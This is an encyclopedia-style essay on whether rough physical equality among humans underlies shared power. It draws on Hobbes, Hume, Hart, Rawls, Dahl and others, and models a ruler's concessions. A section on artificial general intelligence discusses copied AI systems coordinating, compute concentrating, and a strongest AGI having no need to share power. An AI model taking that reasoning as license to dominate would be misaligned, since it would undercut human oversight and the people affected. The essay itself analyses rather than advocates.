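# Rough physical equality among humans as a foundation of shared power

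## How rough equality could lead to shared power

Rough physical equality means that people differ so little in strength and skill that no one can dominate the rest alone for long. Philosophers, anthropologists and political economists have connected it with shared power, in which the people under a government have a regular and effective say over its decisions. The best-known starting point for this idea is *Leviathan* (1651), in which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others.

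The thesis is that rulers have shared power because they had to. A king has to sleep, eats food that other people cook, and has many more subjects than guards. He can't fight a war or bring in a harvest by himself. People who can kill him or stop working for him can make demands, and they have sometimes asked for a council, a charter or a vote. If this is right, shared power rests partly on the rough physical equality of human beings, and it would be less secure if that equality ended.

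An obvious objection is that human bodies have hardly changed since the first states, yet most states were autocracies for most of the last five thousand years. In Britain, only a small part of the population could vote until the reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884. The men who gained the vote were no more able to overpower an aristocrat unarmed than their great-grandfathers had been. Because rough physical equality stayed constant while voting rights expanded, it cannot by itself explain the expansion. It can be at most a background condition, and anyone who defends the thesis has to say what else is needed before it puts pressure on a ruler. The answer depends on which of three claims the defender is making, and writers on the subject often fail to distinguish them.

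### Vulnerability, coalition and indispensability

The claim of equal vulnerability is that almost anyone can kill or disable anyone else. This takes no organisation, since one servant with poison is enough. But a lone attacker is in a poor position to bargain, because his chances depend on secrecy and he loses it when he states his terms. A king who fears a lone killer has good reason to protect himself, for example by hiring a food taster, but little reason to call a parliament, because that would not remove the threat from one man with a grudge.

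Several people acting together can overpower a stronger one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), nobody in the state of nature that Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined in 1754 could hold on to a possession that a slightly cleverer person or a small gang wanted to take. But unlike a lone killer, each member of a coalition has to expect others to turn up, and someone who expects to stand alone will stay at home. A ruler can have a coalition too. An unarmed village can do little against four hundred loyal guards, even though each guard is as easy to kill as anyone else. Something similar happens in Rousseau's account. Once laws and institutions protect property, a few people accumulate far more than the rest and the poor become subject to their will, although nobody has become physically stronger. Coalitions explain well enough why a lone bully does not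 last, but they do not by themselves explain how everyone would get a share of power, since the gang that brings down one master may install itself as the next.

People are indispensable when the powerful need them as soldiers, workers or taxpayers, and they can use that need to press for concessions without violence. A railwayman who could not win a fist fight can still refuse to drive the train. Some scholars link mass armies to votes for ordinary men, and their argument rests largely on the state's need for soldiers, although men with rifles and training also make a dangerous coalition. Being needed does not guarantee concessions, though. Slave owners badly needed their slaves but kept them down for generations, because they could make refusal hurt the slaves far more than it hurt the owners.

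Any of the three claims can fail while the others hold. A pensioner with a gun is dangerous, but a ruler who cares only about revenue could do without him. The few engineers who understand a city's water supply are very hard to replace, but they could not storm a guardhouse. If machines did his subjects' work, a ruler would no longer need his subjects, but they could still poison him as easily as before.

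### Strength and worth

The equality discussed so far is equality in the ability to do harm or to withhold help. The respect has to be specified because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on equality, a statement that two things are equal is incomplete without it. Moral equality, which philosophers also call basic equality, is the separate idea that all human beings have the same moral worth. It is compatible with any difference in strength. A newborn cannot threaten a heavyweight boxer and has nothing to withhold from him, but those who believe in moral equality hold that the two have equal worth.

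People who have tied worth to strength have usually done so to defend a hierarchy. Apologists for slavery in the American South argued that the strong rule the weak throughout nature and that human society should do the same. Mary Wollstonecraft answered a similar argument about women in 1792. Even if women were physically weaker, she asked, why should strength prove that men are superior when nobody otherwise treats it as a source of virtue?

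In *Two Concepts of Basic Equality*, the philosopher Nikolas Kirby (2017) separates equal worth, the view that each person's good has the same moral significance, from equal authority, the view that no one is by nature under anyone else's rule. Rough physical equality has no obvious bearing on equal worth. It could support equal authority, but only with a further premise, because the fact that no one is strong enough to command all the rest does not by itself show that no one is born with the right to. Kirby also distinguishes a moral status from its basis, the ordinary fact that gives people the status. Anyone who offers similar strength as the basis of equal authority has to explain what would follow for a being that was much stronger than the others.

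The causal claim is that rough equality helped to produce shared power, while the justifying claim is that rough equality is a reason why rulers ought to share power. If a shopkeeper pays a gang because it could burn down his shop, the threat fully explains the payment but gives the gang no right to it. Historical evidence bears on the causal claim, but the justifying claim depends on moral argument. If rough equality ended and only the causal claim were true, shared power would lose one of its causes, and the moral case for it would remain, with less physical power to back it. If the justifying claim were also true, shared power would lose part of its moral case as well.

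Hobbes's argument is a reason not to assume that either claim follows easily from the physical fact. He thought people were equal enough to be a danger to one another, and concluded that they should submit to an absolute ruler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy*, he reasoned that almost any government is better than civil war and that governments short of absolute ones tend to collapse into it. If everyone is dangerous, everyone has a reason to want order, but it takes a separate argument to show that the people who live under that order must have a say in it.

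### A rule for when a ruler concedes

A small piece of arithmetic makes the causal claim easier to handle. Imagine a ruler who counts only costs. He concedes a share of power when

p × L > C

where L is the loss that a group can impose on him, p is the chance that the group succeeds, and C is what sharing power would cost him. The product p × L is the group's leverage. The units are arbitrary. Suppose the group could cost him 100, has a 0.3 chance of bringing this off, and wants a parliament that would cost him 20. Its leverage is 30, which is more than 20, so he concedes. Now let him find foreign troops to do most of what the group did for him, so that L falls to 40. Leverage drops to 12 and he refuses, though his subjects are as strong and as angry as they were before. Dividing C by L gives the chance of success at which he changes his mind: 0.2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

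Equal vulnerability typically means a very large loss (L) and a very small chance of it (p). If the king puts the loss of his life at 500 and a lone assassin has a 0.02 chance of killing him, the assassin's leverage is only 10. Even with more leverage, the king would have reason to concede only if doing so ended the threat, an assumption built into the rule. Coalition mainly raises p, since a hundred conspirators with a plan have better odds than one. Indispensability mainly raises L, but it can also raise p, because a ruler whose soldiers refuse to fight has nobody to send against them.

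The political scientist Robert Dahl reasoned in much the same way in *Polyarchy* (1971). He proposed as axioms that a government becomes more likely to tolerate an opposition as the expected cost of toleration falls and as the expected cost of suppression rises. The more suppression costs relative to toleration, the better the prospects for open political competition. Dahl's version makes it easier to see that the ruler can also pay to lower p. If he spends 5 on police in the first example, and they cut the group's chance from 0.3 to 0.1, refusing costs him an expected 10 plus the 5 he has spent. The total is less than 20, so he refuses where he would otherwise have given way.

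The rule also doesn't specify what form the concession takes, and a frightened ruler might well prefer giving a handout to creating a parliament. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that the threat of revolution forced Western elites to widen the vote in the nineteenth century. They built a model to explain why the elites did not stop at handouts. In each period of the model, the poor are able to revolt with probability q. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's capital, and the poor divide what remains. The elite can buy off a revolt by temporarily taxing themselves. But once the danger has passed, they have no reason to go on paying, and the poor know this.

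The elite's response depends on q, which measures how often the poor have opportunities to revolt. If opportunities are rare, a promise of future payments is not credible, and the elite can prevent a revolution only by giving the poor the vote, which the model treats as irrevocable. If opportunities are frequent, the poor can enforce the payments, so the elite can keep power and keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, set up a welfare state. In the model, then, more pressure from the poor can lead the elite to share money instead of power. The one-off comparison of p × L with C shows whether a ruler gives something up, but it is less reliable for predicting whether he gives up power or money.

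A wide franchise is good evidence of shared power only where voters can also turn a government out. Dahl treated the breadth of the right to take part in politics and the freedom to oppose the government in public as separate dimensions. The Soviet Union had universal suffrage but almost no room for opposition, while Britain at the end of the eighteenth century had a highly developed system of opposition but a very small electorate.

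Real rulers are guided by conscience and habit as well as by what they stand to gain or lose. If they and their subjects believe an arrangement is legitimate, they may keep to it even when it leaves them worse off. One explanation historians have offered for the wider franchise is that the elite's values changed. Others are that one faction of the elite brought in new voters to strengthen its own party, or that the middle class pressed for change. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, above all to votes for women, who were about half the adult population. But they judge the threat of revolution to have been the major factor in extending the vote to poorer people in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

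Rulers don't know p either, so they guess it, partly from what has happened to other rulers. After the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, democratic reforms followed in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* cites this sequence in support of the threat hypothesis. Fear of revolution may well have spread to those countries, but newspapers and liberal ideas spread there too, and the sequence of events alone does not show which of them led the kings to reform.

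### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. People disagree about whether anyone has built such a system. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so. Neither specified a test, and there is no generally accepted one, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes.

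Such systems run on compute, the processing capacity of large numbers of specialised chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, treats compute as the key input for both training and running AI systems. Anyone who has a system and enough compute can run another copy of it, with the same abilities and initially the same aims. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* notes that the number of AI chips can double every year, whereas a human population cannot. The *Compute Forecast* from the forecasting project AI 2027 expected that, by about the end of 2027, a leading company would be able to run a million copies of a superintelligent system at fifty times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute.

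Compute also accumulates unevenly, in a way that human size and strength do not. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for the AI company Anthropic and threefold for its rival OpenAI. If two companies started with equal spending and kept up those rates for three years, one would spend 64 times its starting amount and the other 27 times, so the first would be spending more than twice as much as the second.

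For people living under a government that has AGIs at its disposal, the main worry is that they may no longer be indispensable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that a state which no longer depends on human participation for its core functions may respond less to what its citizens want. Among the AGIs themselves, all three claims are in doubt. A weak system may have no means of harming a strong one, and a strong one that can run more copies of itself may have no use for the labour of others. Coalitions would also change, because a million copies with the same aims would coordinate far more easily than a million peasants. Would AGIs be close enough in strength for any of them to need the consent of the rest? If not, could anything else hold the strongest to sharing power?

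## Hobbes's argument that the weakest can kill the strongest

Hobbes thought that a being whom nobody could resist would have a natural right to rule and no reason to share power. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he argued that no human being is that strong. But he reasoned from this equality to war, and from war to the need for an absolute ruler. Anyone who wants to argue from the same equality to shared power has to add some premises and reject some of Hobbes's.

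### From equality to war

Hobbes begins with physical strength. He admits that some people are plainly stronger than others, but says that the weakest can still kill the strongest, "either by secret machination, or by confederacy with others" who are in the same danger. Secret machination would include poisoning a man or stabbing him in his sleep. A confederacy is a coalition, and its members have a motive to join because the strong man threatens all of them.

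Hobbes finds people even more equal in mind. He sets aside eloquence and science, which few people have and nobody has from birth, and considers prudence. He takes prudence to be only experience, which people gain equally if they spend equal time on the same things. He adds, perhaps as a joke, that almost everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and that there is ordinarily no better sign of an equal distribution. This is weak evidence. The political theorist Kinch Hoekstra, in his chapter of S. A. Lloyd's collection *Hobbes Today* (2013), points out that many people may think themselves unusually attractive without all being equally good-looking.

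Hobbes then argues that equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. If two of them want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies. A man who plants a field or builds a good house can expect others to join forces to take it, and perhaps his life, and whoever takes it faces the same danger from the next group. Hobbes calls the resulting distrust "diffidence". The most reasonable protection, in his view, is "anticipation", which means striking first and mastering as many people as possible until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat. Even people with modest wants have to do this, because some others enjoy conquest for its own sake, and anyone who only defends himself will not hold out against them for long. People also fight for reputation, over a word or a smile that they take as an insult.

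Hobbes calls the result a war of every man against every man, by which he means a period in which everyone knows that the others are willing to fight, even when no one is fighting. He compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days, whether or not it is raining at the moment. He asks readers who doubt him to look at their own habits. They carry weapons on journeys, lock their doors at night, and lock their chests against their own children and servants, even though laws and armed officers protect them.

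In *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes gives a more compact argument for equality. The human body is fragile, and a person's strength and wisdom perish with it. People are equals if they can do equal things to one another. Killing is the greatest thing one person can do to another, so people who can kill one another are equals.

Put together with what he says about government, the argument runs as follows:

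1. Among adults, the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies.
2. People who can kill one another are equals.
3. Equals have equal hopes of getting what they want.
4. They often want things that they cannot share.
5. With no common power over them, they cannot trust one another, and attacking first is the safest policy.
6. They therefore live in a state of war.
7. War is worse for everyone than obedience, and a government with divided powers soon leads back to war.
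8. Everyone therefore has reason to obey an undivided sovereign.

### Does the ability to kill make people equal?

Hobbes did not believe people's abilities were literally equal. Hoekstra collects passages in which Hobbes says that people differ greatly in bodily constitution, that the old are more prudent than the young, and that a quick imagination gives one person an advantage over another of the same age. His claim of equality must be that these differences matter little compared with the fact that almost anyone can kill anyone else.

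The English political writer James Tyrrell thought Hobbes's argument proved too much. In 1692 he recalled a story that Pope Adrian IV had choked to death on a fly in his drink. Tyrrell wrote that if the fly had done it on purpose, Hobbes would have had to count it as the Pope's equal.

The problem is that two people may each be able to kill the other but have very different chances of doing it. Hoekstra imagines a fight in which Alpha has a 6 in 10 chance of killing Gamma, and Gamma has a 4 in 10 chance of killing Alpha. If both know roughly what the odds are, Alpha will move to take what they both want and Gamma will back away, so Alpha can dominate Gamma even though either could kill the other.

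A defender of Hobbes could reply that death is infinitely bad, so a 1 in 10 chance of it is as bad as a 9 in 10 chance, and the strong have as much reason as the weak to avoid a fight. But people do not treat death this way. Hoekstra notes that they will cross a busy road because the fruit on the other side is sweeter, and Hobbes himself thought that some would rather die than live with dishonour.

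Hobbes's argument is more plausible if we consider repeated fights. Suppose a strong man fights once a day and has a 1 in 10 chance of dying each time. His chance of surviving a week is 0.9^7, or about 48%, and his chance of surviving thirty days is about 4%. This fits Hobbes's remark in *De Cive* that it would be a miracle if even the strongest lived to old age in the state of nature. The strong man is still much better off than his opponents, most of whom die on the day they meet him, but he too has a good reason to want peace. Hoekstra concludes that Hobbes's argument requires only the absence of inequalities that are overwhelming, widespread and obvious, rather than equality itself. A man who wins nine fights out of ten is therefore compatible with rough equality, since he cannot dominate the rest alone for long.

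The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, but Hobbes gives a reason to think it would fall. He says that a reputation for power is itself power because it attracts people who need protection. If each victory brought in enough followers to halve the risk in the next fight, the strong man would have about an 81% chance of surviving any number of fights, though he would no longer be dominating the rest alone.

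### Coalitions of the strong

The strong can form coalitions just as the weak can. Tyrrell also raised this objection, arguing that if the stronger and wiser man combines with others like himself, the inequality will be greater than before. He added that a strong man may also be cunning, so stealth gives the weak no special advantage. Another early critic, William Lucy, complained in 1657 that by counting confederates Hobbes could make even a fly a match for a man, since a fly with enough company can do anything. Hoekstra concludes that if the weak need a coalition to match the strong, they are not equal to them as individuals.

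These objections defeat the claim that coalitions make everyone equal, but a strong man who relies on twenty friends still has to keep on good terms with them. He can't overpower all twenty, and any one of them could kill him in his sleep. Hobbes makes a similar point in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, where he answers a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that in a state of war, nobody can hope to survive by his own strength or wit without allies. Someone who openly thinks it reasonable to cheat them can stay in the group only as long as the others fail to see that keeping him is a mistake.

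This gives the strong man a reason to keep his word to his allies but no reason to treat anybody else well. A gang can divide its loot fairly among its members and still rob everyone else. So coalitions can force some sharing of power inside the winning group while leaving outsiders worse off than they would have been against a single bully. How widely the leader shares power depends on how many people he needs, and Hobbes's argument does not settle that. His state of nature includes families and larger groups, which can differ in strength far more than two adults do.

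### Children, the sick and women

In 1656 a young French correspondent, François Peleau, objected that some people are ill, insane, small or extremely timid, and cannot do to others what others can do to them. Hobbes's private reply satisfied Peleau enough that he called Hobbes his teacher. In print, Hobbes restricted his claim to adults, and *De Cive* lets the strong subdue those whom the claim leaves out. A healthy man may force a sick one, or an adult a child, to guarantee future obedience. Hobbes says it would be absurd to release someone who is weak and in your power, and so make him both an enemy and strong. People who can't fight back thus have no natural protection against those who can overpower them.

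Other writers had given the father sole dominion over a child on the ground that men were the more excellent sex. Hobbes rejects this in chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, because the difference in strength or prudence between a man and a woman is not always great enough to decide the right without war. He had accepted in an earlier work, in the chapter *Of the Power of Fathers*, that men are usually stronger, but he could not see how an advantage with exceptions could give the father a right over the child in every case.

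In both cases, Hobbes holds that an advantage confers natural authority only if it makes the outcome of a fight certain, which an average advantage does not. According to the scholar Joanne Wright, cited in Simendić (2011), Hobbes was no feminist, but his views on the subject were "provocative and unsettling".

Yet Hobbes observed that the law in actual states mostly gave authority over children to the father, which he explained by saying that fathers had founded most states. If he was right, for centuries men made laws that favoured themselves even though their advantage in strength was too small to settle individual fights. This weakens the hope that rough equality will lead to shared power on its own.

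### Hope, distrust and the first blow

Hobbes's step from equal ability to equal hope is loose. People can have high hopes without the ability to fulfil them, and Hobbes himself thought that almost everyone overestimates his own wisdom. But the belief is enough for his argument, because two men who each expect to win will fight over a field whether or not they are evenly matched. Equality does not make a fight inevitable either, since people who knew they were equals could draw lots, as Hobbes recommends in chapter 15 for things that people can neither divide nor use in common. They cannot settle disputes this way in the state of nature because nobody can count on the loser to accept the result.

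Scholars often compare this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a model in which each of two people does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. Suppose that two neighbours each get 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 0. Each does better by attacking, whether the other keeps the peace (4 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0), so both attack and get 1. If a sovereign imposes a penalty of 2 for attacking, an attacker gets 2 against a peaceful neighbour and -1 against one who also attacks. Each neighbour then does better by keeping the peace, which gives 3 in the first case and 0 in the second.

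Neighbours who meet often might learn to cooperate without a sovereign, each returning good for good and harm for harm. Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, doubts that this would work in Hobbes's state of nature. Such trust has to start in encounters where little is at stake, and someone whose first act of trust gets him killed cannot retaliate. The doubt is reasonable where strangers meet with weapons and no means of escape, but less convincing among people who have known one another since childhood.

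### From war to a sovereign

Hobbes thought people were wretched in the state of nature because they were free and equal, and that they escaped it by setting one person or assembly above the rest. His contemporary Richard Overton, one of the radicals known as the Levellers, used equality to argue for wider popular rights and a weaker king. The royalist Robert Filmer, another contemporary, denied natural equality because he thought rebels relied on it, whereas Hobbes accepted it and still argued for absolute rule.

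Hobbes was not the first to claim that people are naturally equal, or to combine that claim with subordination. The Roman jurist Ulpian wrote in the early third century that all people are equal by natural law, yet Roman law permitted slavery. According to Hoekstra, most Christian writers before Hobbes also accepted natural equality, and most did not use it to argue for equal treatment. Readers who credit Hobbes with inventing the idea may also overestimate what it can achieve politically.

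Hobbes's premise leads to shared power only with further assumptions. One is that subjects can still harm the ruler once the state exists and he commands an army. Another is that they can act together against him, which is harder than uniting against a thief who has no police.

A third requirement is that a government with divided powers can keep the peace. Hobbes denied this, since he saw any division of sovereignty as a war between rival sovereigns, or the start of one. Later history contradicts his view as a general rule. The United States has divided power among a president, a congress and courts since 1789, and has had one civil war in that time. Hobbes does allow the sovereign to be an assembly, and an assembly open to everyone would be a form of shared power. But his argument from equality gives no reason to prefer such an assembly to a king who keeps equally good order.

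Finally, the subjects must want a say in government and not be satisfied without one. A competent despot can satisfy subjects who want only safety, and he may be able to buy off those who want money. The subjects Hobbes describes want safety above all, which is why he can move so quickly from their fear of one another to their obedience.

### The duty to treat others as equals

Hobbes comes closest to demanding equal terms in chapter 15, among his "laws of nature", the rules that reason recommends for staying alive. Aristotle had held that some people are by nature fit to command and others to serve. Hobbes replies that very few people are foolish enough to prefer being governed by others, and that those who think themselves wise rarely win when they fight those who distrust their own wisdom. He argues that if nature has made people equal, they should acknowledge it, and that they should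 admit equality even if nature has made them unequal, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. His ninth law therefore requires everyone to acknowledge others as equals by nature, and he calls breaking it "pride".

In practice, this means that under the tenth law, nobody who enters into peace may keep a right that he would not allow to everyone else. Each person keeps, for example, control of his own body, the use of air and water, and the freedom to move from place to place. The duty is mutual because, as Hobbes explained in chapter 14, a man who gave up his rights while others kept theirs would make himself their prey.

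These are terms among future subjects, and they do not include a share in ruling. Once there is a sovereign, the subjects are equal in that they are all far below him. Hobbes compares them to stars in the presence of the sun. Still, a defender of shared power can use the ninth law to argue that if people who think themselves equal will refuse unequal terms when a state is founded, they may refuse them later too. Hobbes would reply that a second refusal means civil war and that reason forbids it. That reply is persuasive only if limited government is as unstable as he believed.

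The ninth law is also why scholars disagree about what kind of claim the equality is. Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton, who both published books on Hobbes in 1986, are among the philosophers who have analysed the state of nature in terms of rational choice. In such analyses, rough equality is a fact about the parties. If one of the two neighbours could attack without risk and collect 4 every time, a peace worth 3 to him would be a loss, and he would have no reason to accept a sovereign.

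Hoekstra reads Hobbes differently. In *The Elements of Law*, an earlier work, Hobbes observes that the weaker can easily destroy the stronger and concludes that people "ought to admit amongst themselves equality". For Hoekstra, acknowledging someone as an equal means treating him as one, much as a man may acknowledge an adopted child as his son. Like saying "nice to meet you", this can help keep the peace even if nobody checks whether it is true. S. A. Lloyd proposes a third view, that Hobbes partly stipulates equality. Hobbes is describing a condition in which nobody owes obedience to anybody, so he has to assume that nobody is superior enough to emerge as a natural ruler.

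In *Hobbes on Human Equality*, Izukura separates the natural equality that causes war from the equality of rights that makes peace possible, and finds some of Hobbes's arguments ambiguous or inconsistent. Much of the inconsistency disappears if the facts about equality explain why war occurs, and the ninth law's duty to acknowledge others as equals helps explain how peace is possible. The text of the ninth law strongly supports Hoekstra's reading, since the law applies whether or not people are equal. But his reading still requires that people who think themselves equal can make trouble when someone treats them as inferiors. Otherwise, the stronger party would have no need to make peace with them.

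### A being without equals

In chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes considers a ruler with nothing to fear from anyone. He argues that God's right to rule comes from irresistible power, not from any gratitude people owe their creator.

Hobbes starts from the state of nature, where everyone has a right to all things, including a right to reign over everyone else. A right in this sense is only a freedom to act without doing wrong. People give up the right to reign because they cannot enforce it, and because they will never be safe while everyone claims it. Hobbes says that if there had been a man of irresistible power, there would have been no reason why he should not rule and defend everyone at his own discretion. Such a man would have the same right to reign as everyone else, but his power would remove the usual reason for giving it up.

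Hobbes accepts that someone with irresistible power does no wrong by using it, however harshly. In the Bible, God allows Job to suffer terribly although Job has done nothing to deserve it, and when Job complains, God answers by pointing to his own power. Hobbes thinks this answer is correct. But someone who does not believe that everyone starts with a right to everything can reject his conclusion and say that an irresistible tyrant does wrong, even though nobody can stop him.

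Chapters 15 and 31 together make the duty to offer equal terms depend on whether others can resist. A person who is stronger than everyone else but could still lose must offer the rest equal terms, because they can refuse to make peace and their refusal is dangerous to him. A being that could not lose owes them no such terms, even if they think themselves its equals, since they would fight and be defeated. In *De Cive* Hobbes requires the power to be "sure" as well as irresistible, so a man who wins nine fights out of ten is still bound by the ninth law.

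The God of chapter 31 also needs nothing. Hobbes says that God has no ends that human worship could serve, so people have no service to withhold from him. Hobbes does not discuss a king whom nobody could kill but who still depended on farmers for his food. The farmers could not threaten such a king, but they could stop work, and he would have to bargain with them unless he could force them to continue.

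## Hume, Hart and Rawls on those who cannot resist

The farmers who feed an unkillable king can still refuse to work. The Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined creatures who could not refuse anything, because anyone could force them to comply. He thought people would owe such creatures kindness but not justice. Several later philosophers have agreed that justice applies only among beings of roughly equal power. Critics reply that this excludes those who need justice most.

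### Hume's weak creatures

In *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that justice exists only because it is useful. By justice he mainly means rules about property and promises, a narrower meaning than is usual today. He varies one circumstance of human life at a time and asks whether such rules would still be useful. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would divide things into mine and yours, just as nobody divides up the air. If people cared as much about their neighbours as about themselves, they would not need boundary stones. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will save them, whoever owns it. Hume concludes that the rules are not binding in these cases because they are no longer useful.

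Hume then imagines a rational species living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". The "laws of humanity" would require people to treat these creatures gently, but the creatures would have no rights and no property. They would keep their possessions only as long as humans let them.

Under the rule p × L > C, the creatures have no leverage because p is zero. They might be very useful to their masters, but that gives them no bargaining power because they cannot withhold anything.

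On Hume's account, justice requires that people have something to gain from one another, as well as some power to resist. If every human being could survive and reproduce alone, he argues, people would have no dealings with one another and no use for justice. He says its rules begin in the family, spread when several families form a society, and spread further when societies deal with one another to mutual advantage.

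He mentions three real cases. He says humans plainly stand in this relation to animals. He also says Europeans were so superior to American Indians that they were "tempted" to imagine themselves in the same position, and threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Hume's wording suggests that he thought they were mistaken. The example is still discouraging, because humanity was the only protection he had left his weak creatures, and the Europeans abandoned it along with justice.

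His third case is women. Men acting together have the bodily force to keep women in something like slavery, and Hume says that in many countries they do. Yet he thinks women can usually break up this coalition by charm and persuasion, and so share in men's rights. He was too optimistic, since under the English common law of his day a married woman's money and goods belonged to her husband. But he had noticed a real weakness in coalitions of the strong. Their members may care more about some outsiders than about one another.

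### Consent at first, opinion afterwards

Hume addresses shared power more directly in two essays. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he observes that people are nearly equal in bodily strength and, before education, even in mental powers. One man's strength and courage could never subject a multitude to him, so Hume concludes that the first governments must have rested on consent. He thinks a chieftain probably gained his influence in war and ruled "more by persuasion than command", and that people obeyed him on particular occasions because they could see that it helped.

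This is as direct an argument from rough equality to shared power as any in the period, but Hume confines it to the beginning of government. He says that almost all governments in his own day and in recorded history began in conquest or usurpation. In his account, a bold man at the head of an army can rule a people a hundred times more numerous than his supporters by stopping his enemies from meeting or learning how many they are. Even his own soldiers may want him gone, but none of them knows that the others do.

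Suppose such a ruler has 1,000 soldiers, a mutiny would succeed if 300 took part, and 600 would join if they expected enough others to do so. If each of the 600 believes that only 100 others are willing, none of them will mutiny. Together they could remove the ruler, but he is safe as long as they underestimate how many others would join.

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), Hume found it surprising how easily the few govern the many, since "Force is always on the side of the governed". He concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them. People may believe that the government benefits them, that the ruler has a right to power, or that the existing distribution of property is rightful. Fear is secondary, because a tyrant's own strength "can reach but a small way", and to frighten many people he needs other men who will carry out his threats.

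Hume's essay supports part of the equality thesis. If no ruler can govern by his own strength, every ruler depends on other people, for the physical reason Hobbes described. But a ruler can depend on opinion without sharing power. Hume says his maxim holds for the most despotic governments as well as the freest, and people who believe God appointed their king may obey him without wanting a vote.

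The ruler also does not need everyone's good opinion. Hume concedes that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but says he had to lead his mamluks or praetorian guard like men. The governed have force on their side only if they include the soldiers. If the soldiers are a separate and contented group, the ruler can ignore millions of subjects as long as he satisfies those few thousand people.

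Hume explains the growth of Parliament's power differently. He says a class that owns much of a country's property may go without political power for centuries if the original constitution gives it none, but it can gradually enlarge even a small initial share, as the House of Commons did in England. On this view, wealth and an existing share of power matter much more than rough physical equality.

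### Hart on why restraint pays

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the idea its best-known modern form. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he asked which rules a society must have if its members want to survive. He started from five facts he thought too obvious to dispute. People are vulnerable to attack, are approximately equal, and have limited altruism, limited resources, and limited understanding and strength of will. None of these is a necessary truth. If humans had shells that made them immune to attack, one obvious reason for forbidding killing would disappear.

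Hart describes humans as approximately equal and reminds readers that "even the strongest must sleep". He thought that this approximate equality, more than any other fact, makes obvious the need for mutual forbearance, in which each person gives up attacking others because they give it up too.

Suppose an ordinary man in a place without rules gains 5 a year by robbing his neighbours and loses 8 because they rob him. A rule against robbery, if everyone keeps it, leaves him 3 better off. Now suppose one man is immensely strong and hardly needs to sleep. He gains 50 a year from robbery and loses nothing, so the same rule leaves him 50 worse off. Hart says such men might have much to gain from aggression and little from restraint.

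Equality also matters to enforcement. Some people will always be tempted to enjoy the protection of the rules while breaking them, so those who keep the rules need a way to punish those who don't. They can normally do so because together they are stronger than any likely group of wrongdoers. If a few individuals were vastly more powerful than the rest, that might no longer be true, and trying to punish them could be as dangerous as leaving them alone.

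Hart expected the weak in that situation to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their protection. Because resources are scarce, there would be several rival strongmen, each with his own followers. The strongmen might keep an uneasy peace for fear of defeat, and accept rules on matters they did not think worth a fight.

Hart saw something similar among states, which have always differed in strength far more than individuals do. For centuries, he wrote, organised punishment of states was impossible, and international law covered only matters that did not affect their vital interests. He wondered whether atomic weapons would make states more equal in power once every state had them. That question can't be answered yet, because only nine states have them today.

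Like Hobbes's argument, Hart's supports rules that a king could enforce as well as a parliament could. It does not guarantee that the rules will protect everybody. A society has to offer mutual forbearance to enough of its members to keep the system going, but Hart says it can hold the rest down by force. He recalls a scene in *Huckleberry Finn* where Huck says that a steamboat explosion hurt no one but killed a black man, and Aunt Sally answers that this was lucky, because sometimes people do get hurt. The slaves of the American South were as strong as their owners, and both had to sleep, but the owners were armed and organised and prevented the slaves from organising.

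Hart adds that courts, officials and a central legislature make this danger worse. They bring large gains in certainty and efficiency, but the people who control them can use this centralised power to oppress those "with whose support it can dispense" more easily than anyone could in a simpler society. Being indispensable therefore matters more to ordinary people once a state exists.

### Rawls and Gauthier

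The American philosopher John Rawls took over the condition from Hume and Hart. In the 1999 revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he lists the "circumstances of justice", the conditions under which human cooperation is possible and necessary. People live together in one territory. They are similar enough in physical and mental powers that no one can dominate the rest, and others can block anyone's plans by uniting. Resources are moderately scarce, and people have different aims, so they make conflicting claims. Without these conditions, Rawls says, there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be none for physical courage if nothing threatened life and limb.

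Yet Rawls did not want anyone's share to depend on their power. He discusses an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite in which Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist, have to divide up the evenings on which they play. Matthew would rather both play at once than neither, while Luke prefers silence to the noise. Matthew can therefore threaten to play no matter what Luke does, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls rejects this result because, in his view, a division that reflects who can make the better threat is not a conception of justice.

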